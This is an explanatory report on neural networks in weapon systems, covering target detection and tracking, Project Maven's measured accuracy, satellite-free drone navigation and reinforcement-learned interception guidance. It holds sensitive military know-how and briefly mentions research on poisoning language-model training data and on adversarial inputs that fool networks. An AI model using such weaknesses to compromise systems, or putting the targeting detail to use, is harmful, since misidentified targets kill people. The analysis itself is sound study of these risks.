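# Neural-network AI agents in weapon systems: navigation, target tracking, threat assessment, and the trade-off between speed and human oversight

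## What a weapon system with learned components consists of

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using data. Ordinary software follows rules that people wrote. Armed forces are adding neural networks to missiles, drones, air-defence batteries and the software that staffs use to pick targets. Most of this equipment used to run on fixed rules, and much of it still does. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems* (Chakour, 2022), a survey for the US Department of Defense, describes conventional American weapons as mostly automated systems that rely on preprogrammed rules.

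Advocates of learned components expect faster decisions, and weapons that keep working when an enemy jams satellite navigation or the radio link. Critics reply that neural networks fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and that a person would often have caught the error in the seconds saved. Each side can be right about a different component, so this section starts with what the components do.

### The engagement chain

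An air-defence unit guarding an air base might have a radar, a command post, some launchers and a crew. When an unexpected aircraft appears at the edge of the radar's range, the unit's response follows eight steps, called the engagement chain: detect, track, identify, assess the threat, assign a weapon, approve, engage, and check the result. Military doctrines divide this process differently. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published doctrines into four broad phases. They add that in practice the phases overlap and the process can return to earlier ones.

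Detection means separating the aircraft's echo from rain, birds and electronic noise. The traditional method combines a threshold, which counts any echo above a set strength, with an operator who knows what clutter looks like on a screen. A network trained on recorded echoes or camera images can instead output a score for "aircraft". One echo gives only one position, so the unit also needs a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position and motion built from successive readings. For decades, systems have computed tracks with hand-derived formulas that predict where the object should be next and correct the prediction when the next reading arrives. Networks can help with tasks such as matching readings to objects when several aircraft fly close together, or merging radar with camera data.

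Then the crew has to find out whose aircraft it is. They send a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and they compare the track with flight plans and agreed air corridors. A missing reply is weak evidence, because the aircraft could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. At this step, a network can estimate the type of aircraft from its image or radar signature. The next step, threat assessment, is to judge whether the object is hostile and how urgent the danger is. Officers used to judge this from speed, height, heading and time to arrival, often with a scoring table. A trained model can score dozens of tracks at once using the same quantities.

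The next step is weapon-target assignment, which means deciding which launcher should fire at which threat and what the unit should hold back. Officers did this with rules of thumb or a conventional optimisation program. A learned alternative exists at least in simulation. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes GhostPlay, a research project with German military backing in which one piece of software might stage a drone-swarm attack while another tries to optimise the air defence against it in real time.

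At the approval step, an officer says yes or no. A network can change this step without taking it over, because the officer may now work from a ranked list and a recommendation instead of raw tracks and a telephone. After approval, the interceptor follows a steering formula to a predicted meeting point, and a sensor in its nose finds the target at the end. Networks can recognise the target, steer the interceptor, or do both. Afterwards, somebody checks whether the track has vanished or the target is still flying. For targets on the ground, image software can help estimate the damage.

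It is largely secret how many of these steps run on neural networks in any fielded battery, and Wood and colleagues say they had to extrapolate for the less documented systems in their survey. The order of the steps matters regardless. A wrong label at the identification step raises the threat score, which moves the aircraft up the list, and the officer who reads the recommendation may no longer see how uncertain the original label was.

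### How training sets a network's behaviour

The basic unit of a network is an artificial neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a function that shapes the output:

$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Engineers arrange these units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. By the convention Chakour reports, a network is "deep" if it has three or more such layers and the function $\varphi$ is nonlinear. For the unknown aircraft, the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and the outputs might be one score each for "fighter", "airliner" and "drone".

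The commonest way to train such a network uses labelled data, meaning images that people have already marked with the right answer. Training software feeds in an image, compares the scores with the label and expresses the error as a single number, the loss $L$. A procedure called backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and every weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces it:

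$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. After many repetitions, the scores mostly match the labels. Nobody has written a rule about wing shapes, so an inspector has no rule to read.

Developers use reinforcement learning for tasks such as flying, where no right answer exists for each moment. The software acts in a simulator and receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make actions that earned more reward more likely.

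Both methods produce weights that do well on average over the examples or simulated flights used in training, with no guarantee for other inputs. A network can overfit, which means it fits the noise and outliers in its training set so closely that it does badly even on new data of the same kind. A network that did not overfit can still fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those it meets in use. For example, a network trained on summer images of aircraft still outputs scores in a snowstorm, and those scores may look as confident as the ones it gave for summer images.

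Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, use the term brittleness for performance that often falls quickly outside the training data, even under changes that a human would expect to be irrelevant. They add that narrow testing can also cause this. If developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, and keep tuning it until it passes, they fit the network to the test ground, and its performance can drop in the tropics even though the training set included tropical images. Their weapons examples, such as a targeting model that saw forests in training and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, are scenarios, not recorded incidents. The effect is well documented in civilian AI, but only tests of a particular weapon can show how large it is in that weapon.

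Distribution shift is a worse problem in war than in fields such as medical imaging, because the enemy has a reason to cause it with decoys, new paint or a new type of drone. Simulation also leaves a gap between training and real conditions from the start, because no simulator exactly reproduces real air, sensors and opponents.

The size of a training set is a poor guide to how much of this a network can withstand. The image-recognition software in the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals about nine hours of cinema film, or under four hours at the frame rate of a fast computer display, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon. Their calculation is correct, but a buyer would need to know how varied the images are, which the frame count does not show. Well-chosen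 stills of many vehicles in many conditions could be far more useful than nine hours of footage of one road, and Wood and colleagues themselves think the developers probably selected the frames with care.

### Three things that go by the name of AI agent

An AI agent is software that takes in observations and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Writers on military AI use the term for at least three kinds of program, which have little in common except that they all contain a neural network.

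A perception network turns sensor data into labels and scores, and its typical error is a wrong label. Examples are the Cheongeom's image recognition and the network that scores the unknown aircraft as "fighter". Strictly speaking, such a network is hardly an agent, because it makes no choices. It counts as one only when somebody connects its output directly to the next step in the chain.

A learned steering controller receives speed, position and the target's motion, and chooses commands for control surfaces or motors many times a second. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The German company Helsing tested its Centaur software, a large system of a related type, in a Gripen E fighter. Centaur flew the aircraft and fought a second, piloted Gripen while a human on board supervised. Helsing says the software can gather decades of virtual air-combat experience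 in 24 hours, though this reflects the simulator's speed more than the quality of the experience. Millions of simulated rounds can produce strategies no pilot would think of. Wood and colleagues see this as both the method's attraction and its danger, because such strategies are hard to predict or explain.

The third kind is a language-model agent. A language model is a large network trained to continue text. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it query databases or run other programs, feeding the results back in as more text, and repeating this until it produces an answer. An officer in the command post might ask which launchers can still reach the unknown aircraft and get back a proposed course of action, meaning a plan that matches weapons to tasks. Palantir, an American software company, advertises a plain-language query tool of this general kind for its MetaConstellation intelligence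 platform. Wood and colleagues hold that everything a language model writes is a fabrication that often happens to be true. Even on a weaker view, the practical difficulty is that a false sentence in a fluent briefing looks just like a true one. Wood and colleagues also cite research in which as few as 250 planted items in the training data were enough to compromise a model.

A steering controller issues commands too quickly for anyone to review them individually, so any control people have over it comes from testing it beforehand and limiting where and when it operates. A language-model agent produces a document, and a person could in principle check every line, if the wish to act quickly still leaves time to do so.

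### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, defines them in nearly the same words. The definition does not require AI, as Blanchard and Bruun stress, and some classifications include landmines. Automatic weapons that follow fixed rules have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, which loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source, dates from the late 1980s. The radar-guided Phalanx guns that defend American warships against incoming missiles are older.

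A decision-support system ranks options, recommends actions or summarises information for a person who makes the decision. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish them from autonomous weapons by where they act and how they do harm. An autonomous weapon works only in the phase where force is used, and if it mistakes an airliner for a bomber, it attacks unless something intervenes. Decision support can shape every phase from the first target list to the damage report, and its mistakes do harm only when a person believes them and acts on them. This human step can be a safeguard if the person is able to question the output and does so. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely.

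Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot engage until somebody approves. With a human *on* the loop, it engages by itself unless somebody stops it in time. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can approve or stop the engagement, as with a Harpy after launch. A change of mode can turn the American Patriot air-defence system from decision support into an autonomous weapon, using the same radar and missiles. In manual mode, the system detects and selects the target and the operator engages it, while in "auto-fire" mode the system also engages it independently.

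Blanchard and Bruun lean towards making the label depend on configuration, orders and rules of engagement. Governments have leaned towards basing it on the machine itself. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a characterization by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair reported to the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention on certain conventional weapons. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the group's session, the chair explains that the wording depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Read literally, that would seem to cover a Patriot even if its crew always keeps it in manual mode.

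According to the chair, a crew that singles out a particular formation of aircraft has determined the targets. But if the crew only sets a class, such as any fast object approaching the base, and the system finds the members of that class by itself, setting the class does not exclude the system from the characterization.

### Which systems the criticism is about

Because a weapon system can have so many parts, a claim like "AI in weapons is unreliable" doesn't specify what is unreliable. Wood and colleagues argue that researchers and governments should avoid the word "AI" as far as possible and name the particular system. Their examples raise different concerns. Facial recognition raises concerns about bias based on people's appearance. Software that transcribes intercepted radio traffic does not, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. For a missile that recognises its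 target in the last seconds of flight, the concern is mostly reliability, whereas a program that nominates people as targets also lets its users offload a grave moral decision. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that uses a language model to search the department's own policies, avoids many of the usual objections to language models because it mainly retrieves documents and seldom writes them. A valid criticism of one of these systems may therefore not apply to another, and a single rule for all of them would probably not suit any.

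The advice is good, but some criticism does apply to learned components in general, because distribution shift threatens every trained network in the chain, from the detector to the steering controller. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that several approaches share certain features. They also leave out the circumstances of use for reasons of length, while granting that these usually matter more than the system itself in determining whether a use is permissible. The Patriot supports this point, since one cannot tell from its name alone who fires.

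Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want precision, but they want it in order to draw one line around the systems that need special oversight. They propose two criteria, and a system must meet both:

1. Machine-learning methods such as neural networks are necessary for the system to function, and they bring risks specific to AI, such as misidentified targets, unpredictable escalation, drift after deployment or poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings.
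2. At least one capability that depends on those methods feeds into decisions or advice about using lethal force and works to some extent autonomously, whether or not a person oversees it.

The original Harpy fails the first criterion because it homes on radar signals in a simple, predictable way. Software that predicts when a fighter's engine needs maintenance may meet the first but fails the second. A network that identifies the unknown aircraft for the air-defence crew meets both, even if an officer approves every shot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include this last case deliberately, because they distrust labels such as "human in the loop". A loitering munition can switch between human-authorised and self-executed attacks during a mission, and people who formally hold the decision often defer to a flawed recommendation when time is short.

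Their term for any system that meets the criteria, "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", is odd because two of their examples cannot fire anything. These are Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System targeting software, and Lavender, an Israeli database that scores people as possible targets. Such broad criteria make sense for deciding which systems to inspect more closely, because bad advice can kill people just as a bad seeker can. But as a definition of a weapon, they erase the distinction between direct and indirect harm that Blanchard and Bruun carefully maintain.

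The criteria are also less behaviour-based than Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest. The first depends on how engineers built the system as well as how it behaves, so a rule-based system that misidentified aircraft as often as a neural network would not receive the extra scrutiny.

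## Detecting, identifying and tracking targets

Detection, identification and tracking, the first three steps of the engagement chain, mostly determine how often a weapon system mistakes one aircraft or vehicle for another. If the detector misses an aircraft, the crew has nothing to identify. A correct identification can also be attached to the wrong track.

### What a detector takes in and puts out

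An image reaches a network as a grid of numbers. A colour camera supplies three per pixel, for red, green and blue. An infrared camera supplies one, which depends on the heat radiation from that spot, so a running engine stands out at night. Radar sends radio pulses and records the strength, delay and frequency shift of the echoes. Software uses these to calculate an object's distance and how fast it is approaching. Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, combines echoes from many points along a flight path into a picture of the ground, and works through cloud and in the dark. A vehicle that is obvious in one kind of picture can be faint in another. Katarina Doctor of the US Naval Research Laboratory told Naval Aviation News (2026) that an object's signature changes with its material, the weather and the type of sensor.

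The network outputs a list of detections, each with a location (usually a box around part of the image), a class such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey, separates the detection stage, which finds the regions of a large image that might hold a target, from the classification stage, which identifies what is there. Many current networks do both in one pass. The Maven Smart System shows the result as a yellow box on live satellite or drone video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

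The score can be read as a probability only if the network is right in, say, 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8, and often it isn't. Developers can check this on test images and rescale the scores until they match, but the match then holds only for images like those. In fog, the network might be right in only half the cases it scores at 0.8.

### Where to set the alarm

Somebody has to choose the score above which the system reports a detection. Raising this threshold reduces the number of rocks and birds reported as targets, but it also causes the system to miss more real targets. These tend to be the small, distant and half-hidden ones, which score poorly.

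False-alarm rates that sound tiny can still be a nuisance, because a detector makes so many decisions. Suppose a camera guarding the air base from the previous section runs at 30 frames a second, and its detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 frames:

$$\frac{10{,}000 \text{ frames}}{30 \text{ frames per second}} \approx 333 \text{ seconds}$$

A camera that raises a false alarm about every five and a half minutes produces roughly 259 a day. With twelve such cameras, the crew gets a false alarm every 28 seconds. If three real intruders appear that day and the system detects them all, only about one in a thousand alarms from the twelve cameras is real.

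An obvious remedy is to require the same detection in two consecutive frames. This removes flickering noise, but not a rock that resembles a truck, because the rock will still resemble one a thirtieth of a second later. Errors in successive frames are therefore not independent. If they were, the false-alarm rate would fall to one in 100 million, or about one false alarm per camera every 39 days.

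The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. A crew with time for a second look can tolerate many false alarms. When a missile selects its target in the last seconds of flight, no one can check the alarm, so a false one may mean a strike on the wrong object. A detection rate also means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate, which most published military figures omit.

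### How a track is built

Tracking software repeats a cycle of predicting, matching and correcting each time the sensor delivers new readings.

Take a radar that sweeps the sky every four seconds and an aircraft 20,000 metres away, closing at 200 metres a second. The software predicts that at the next sweep the aircraft will be at 19,200 metres. It then looks for a reading inside a region around that prediction, called a gate, and finds one at 19,260 metres. Both numbers contain error, so the software settles on a point between them:

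$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

Here $z$ is the reading, $P$ is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the reading. If the prediction and the reading are equally uncertain, $K$ is one half and the new estimate is 19,230 metres. The aircraft has also covered less distance than predicted, so the software slightly lowers its estimate of the speed before it predicts again. This is the simplest form of the Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s. When a sweep produces no reading, the software continues the track from its prediction, $P$ grows, and the next reading gets more weight.

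When several aircraft are in the air, matching each reading to the right track is harder than the arithmetic of tracking. The software commonly picks the set of matches with the smallest total gap between predictions and readings, which works well while the aircraft are far apart.

Suppose a friendly aircraft is flying north-east and an unidentified one south-east, so that their paths cross. The crew has queried the friendly aircraft's transponder, received the right reply and labelled its track "friend". Near the crossing point, the two echoes merge into one for three sweeps, or twelve seconds. The software extends both tracks in a straight line and so predicts that the friendly aircraft will come out on the northern side. But both pilots turn while the echoes are merged, and the friendly aircraft comes out to the south. The software then assigns the unidentified aircraft's echo to the "friend"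 track because it is close to the predicted position. From then on, the unidentified aircraft is labelled "friend" and the friendly one "unknown".

The original identification was correct, as is every later reading, and both tracks look smooth. An officer asked to approve a shot at the "unknown" track would have a transponder record on file showing that the other aircraft was the friend.

Engineers have several ways to make swaps rarer. The software can keep both possible pairings until later readings make one more likely, or a network can compare the objects' appearance before and after the crossing, though this helps little if they are two drones of the same model. A crew can also treat any identification from before the crossing as expired and query the transponder again. This is probably the most reliable fix for friendly aircraft with working transponders, but it takes a few seconds,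 which the crew may feel it can't spare.

### Measured accuracy

Most published figures on fielded systems come from Project Maven, and they are old. In its first trial, in late 2017, the software labelled people, cars and buildings in video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. Its accuracy was about 60% after a few days and about 80% just over a week later, after several updates, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

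Other early users had worse results. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, described how the first models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. Drawing on Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar terrain can't fully explain the errors.

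In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, Bloomberg reported (and Nordot repeated) that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The published figures don't include soldiers' accuracy in snow or a false-alarm rate for either side.

No newer public comparison of this kind seems to exist. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Vice Admiral Whitworth, speaking to The Cipher Brief as the agency's head, raised the idea of a report card, but the figure he gave was for speed, an 80% improvement in delay within a year. Maven has very likely improved a lot since 2024, given how far commercial image recognition has come. Whether it still trails a trained analyst, and by how much, is not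 public.

Independent research describes its test conditions more openly. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors, none trained on military images, on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles from a French military site and a Norwegian test facility. The detectors only had to tell "person" from "vehicle". The best one reached an average precision of nearly 30%. Average precision combines missed targets and false alarms over all possible thresholds, so this does not mean the detector found 30% of the targets. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on ground-level footage. Small objects seen from the air remained hard for every model to detect.

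Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial, and their result supports this. It can't show how well a military with its own image library would do. It also can't isolate the effect of snow, because the snow was only in Norway, where all the ground-level video was shot, and all the aerial video came from France.

Targets are hard to detect from above largely because they take up so little of the image. Whitworth contrasted an airport passport gate, where the face fills about 80% of the picture, with a satellite image in which the object of interest fills about 0.02%. In a one-million-pixel image, that is about 200 pixels, or a patch of roughly 14 by 14.

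### What the network has actually learned

A network can also achieve high accuracy by recognising the background rather than the target. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99%. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a modern network on the remaining thin frame of ground. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground clutter, so a network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

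Shaya then used a newer, larger dataset. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced it because MSTAR's ideal conditions could not show that recognition was solved. The dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil) and tested them on three cluttered ones (factory, urban and woodland).

| What the network received | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
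|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Guessing would score 2.5%. The drop from 96.8% to 22.8% measures the effect of distribution shift. The middle row shows that the network did better on new ground when the background was removed, so the background had been misleading it. This wasn't the main cause of the drop, however, since accuracy on the vehicle alone also fell by more than 60 points. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and scored 16.8% on the new scenes.

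Performance also depends on viewing angle. Networks scored 83 to 89% at the downward viewing angles they had trained on, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Adding more training angles did not help when the total number of images was fixed.

For weapons, the most worrying result may be the effect of incomplete image libraries. Shaya gave most vehicle types training images at the test angle and left a few without. At a gap of 45 degrees, the types left out scored 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. The network assigned most of their images to types it had better examples of. An army usually has many more pictures of some vehicles than of others, so these errors would tend to fall on those with fewer pictures.

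The test was severe because forty civilian models are harder to tell apart than a tank and a bus, and a military would train on more than two scenes. Still, the result shows that a 97% score on familiar ground is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ground. Maven has had to make such a move, from the deserts of the 2000s wars to the South China Sea, as Manson discussed with The Wire China.

### Weather, camouflage and decoys

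Many ordinary changes can have this effect. *SULAND v2* (2026), a set of images for finding landmines on the surface, lists soil texture, vegetation, shadows, camera angle, slope and season, among others. The passage of time can also have this effect. Manson calls this algorithmic drift, though the battlefield is what changes if a system's weights stay fixed. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army changing its uniforms during a war.

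Opponents will also cause errors on purpose, for example by using camouflage to make targets harder to detect or identify. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used real photographs of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting and multi-spectral covers, which are designed to work against more than one kind of sensor. The vehicles generally remained visible, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. But most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground. At long range, where camouflage is most effective, failing to detect the vehicle is presumably the bigger problem.

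Decoys add false evidence, and they fooled human observers long before neural networks existed. A decoy can be worth its price even if it fools someone only briefly, because it can use up an interceptor or an analyst's attention. A crew swamped with false targets is also tempted to raise the threshold for declaring a target, which makes the crew miss more real ones.

Adversarial inputs, a problem specific to learned systems, are changes, often slight, calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. A person looking at the same picture may notice nothing wrong. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) point out in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that militaries often adapt large public models, which an opponent can download and study. Adapting such a model changes only a small part of it, so a weakness in the original probably survives. It is much less clear how often these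 attacks work outside the laboratory, where dirt, distance and motion interfere. Ordinary camouflage, such as paint and netting, may be enough to defeat the network without them.

### Whether sensors and people offset each other's errors

The usual reply is that no serious military relies on a single network. Whitworth wants several overlapping sources to support every positive identification. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, citing Manson's book. Human analysts also review the labels.

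If their errors are independent, two sensors give a crew a better trade-off between misses and false alarms than one sensor could. Suppose an infrared camera and a radar each miss 10% of targets. If an alarm from either one is enough, a target slips through only when both fail, which happens 1% of the time, but there are nearly twice as many false alarms. If the crew requires both to agree, false alarms almost disappear, but misses rise to 19%.

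Errors with a common cause spoil this. If each sensor misses a share $p$ of targets and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then both miss together with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 10% and $\rho$ at 0.5, that comes to 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent sensors. A camera and a radar fail for different reasons in fog, so combining them there should help a good deal, but two cameras may fail together even if they use different networks. Feldman and colleagues warned that the field tends towards one "best" model for each kind of data, which becomes a single point of failure. The study by Liezenga and colleagues illustrates this, since seven of its eight detector families had trained on the same public photo collection, MS COCO.

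Whitworth mentioned three trials that combined different kinds of data and said they would make a difference, without giving results. The case for combining sensors is strong in principle, but there are no public measurements of how well it works in Maven.

How many targets analysts and software find together depends on how they divide the work. Suppose the 2024 figures are accurate and soldiers and software make independent errors. If both search every image and either can report a tank, together they find $1 - 0.16 \times 0.40$, or about 94%. If the soldiers only confirm or reject what the software has flagged, they find $0.84 \times 0.60$, or about 50%, far below the 84% that soldiers find alone, because reviewing flagged objects removes false alarms but can't recover targets the software missed. CSIS describes Maven as flagging objects of interest so that analysts can concentrate on those,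 which is closer to the second arrangement. There may be no alternative, since there is more imagery than anyone could watch.

It is also doubtful that human reviewers judge targets independently of the software. One officer quoted in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with it: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person working at that pace adds very little information of their own.

People and software have complemented each other in real operations. During a live US raid, an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. In another case, people took about 40 seconds to notice a farmer crossing a field that US forces were about to strike, and called off the attack in time. The software had detected the farmer much sooner.

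*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a US special forces raid in October 2019 on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but its output contained no information about who was inside.

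## Navigation and interception guidance

A drone pilot depends on two radio signals, one from navigation satellites that gives the drone its position and another that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. An enemy can jam either signal by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequency, or spoof the drone by feeding it a false position. A drone that loses both signals has only its own sensors and software to rely on, so armed forces want to put more autonomy on board.

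Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot's link to the drone often fails in the last seconds of an attack, when the pilot most needs it. Drones bound for targets deep in Russia must cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. Ukraine's own jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones too. Even without jamming, a hill can block the signal, and commands can lag by two or three seconds.

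Some drones resist jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

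### Finding a position without satellites

The oldest substitute for satellites is inertial navigation. Sensors measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the acceleration to get speed and the speed to get distance. No jammer can interfere with this, but the computer adds up any error in the acceleration twice. A constant error $b$ produces a position error after time $t$ of

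$$\Delta x = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

If $b$ is 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 1.8 metres after one minute and by 180 metres after ten. Rotation sensors add further errors, because if the computer calculates the drone's tilt incorrectly, it counts part of gravity as sideways motion.

A camera can slow the drift. In a method called visual odometry, software follows features on the ground from one frame to the next to work out how far the drone has moved. But the software measures each step from the previous one, so, as *SASGeo* (2026) points out, the error still grows until something outside the drone corrects it.

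A stored map can provide that correction. The software compares the camera's view with satellite or aerial pictures whose coordinates it has, finds the best match and moves its position estimate towards the matching location. Neural networks often make the comparison, because two pictures of the same place can have very different pixels. *NGPS* (2026), one such system, had a typical position error of 2.94 metres over five test sequences, at 60 to 150 metres above the ground.

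Image matching depends on distinctive features in the scene. *NGPS* did worse over farmland, and it needs a height of at least about 40 metres for the camera's view to resemble a satellite picture. *OrthoTrack* (2026), which matches against public aerial photographs, was accurate to less than a metre over dense city scenes with distinctive buildings. It failed at low height over roads, where lane markings repeat and traffic moves. Across three benchmarks, it produced a valid position in more than 99.7% of frames.

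Weather can also degrade camera images. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a Ukrainian test in which light rain blurred the camera of an attack drone that was steering by images of its target. The drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself.

War also changes the ground after it has been photographed. Networks can learn to ignore differences in season or light, but *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) notes that this does not help when the landmarks themselves are missing. A shelled town may have lost the buildings that made it recognisable. A low failure rate over intact cities is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would work at the front.

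A drone's behaviour after a failed match matters as much as how often matches fail. *NGPS* returns to visual odometry until it finds another match, but a large jump in position can put the right match outside its search area. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* describes systems that keep a single position estimate, drift when matches weaken, and continue with the wrong plan "with undiminished confidence". *SASGeo* lists a calibrated option to reject ambiguous matches among the requirements for safety-critical use. This seems right, because skipping a doubtful match adds a little drift, while accepting a false one gives the drone a wrong position that its software treats as reliable.

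Some of Ukraine's long-range drones navigate by comparing sensor readings with stored satellite and terrain data, according to an industry representative who spoke to CSIS. The Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but a person still flies most of its final approach.

### Steering towards a moving target

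A map can't guide an interceptor to a moving target, so interceptors use a rule that sailors use to avoid collisions. If another ship gets closer while its bearing stays the same, the two ships will collide. Under proportional navigation, the classical method for guided missiles, the interceptor measures how fast the direction to the target is rotating and turns in proportion until the rotation stops. It will then hit the target if the direction stays constant and the distance keeps shrinking. A simpler method, pure pursuit, keeps the interceptor pointed at the target, but it usually ends in a chase from behind.

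The guidance system has three parts. A filter estimates the target's motion from noisy readings, the steering rule uses that estimate to set the change of course, and an autopilot turns that change into movements of the control surfaces. Each part relies on an assumption that can fail. The filter assumes that the target manoeuvres in certain ways, the steering rule needs the target to stay in view, and the autopilot was tuned for airflow that may differ from the actual airflow.

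Researchers hope that a network trained by reinforcement learning will perform better when these assumptions fail, because its simulated training can include targets that dodge and sensors that cut out. Such a network can replace one or more of the three parts.

### Results in simulation

van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, replaced both the steering rule and the autopilot of a small propeller aircraft. Their network receives an estimate of the target's position and motion, based on camera images, along with the aircraft's own motion. It puts out throttle and control-surface commands. They compared it with proportional navigation and pure pursuit, and counted an interception when the aircraft came within 3 metres of the target.

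Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, replaced only the autopilot and kept proportional navigation. Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase*, kept a standard filter and added a network that predicts upcoming changes in the target's acceleration. Both studies simulated an interceptor that must hit a very fast, dodging target directly, so they counted a hit only if it passed within 25 centimetres of the target. They ran 5,000 simulated engagements per case, while van Hamersveld and colleagues ran 144 for each condition they varied.

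| Study and simulated case | With the network | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| van Hamersveld and colleagues, manoeuvring target | 78% | 62% |
| van Hamersveld and colleagues, fast target flying straight | 70% | 92% |
| Gaudet, mild disturbances and a dodging target | 95% | 70% |
| Gaudet, ideal conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Gaudet and colleagues, weaving or abruptly dodging target | 62% | 47% |
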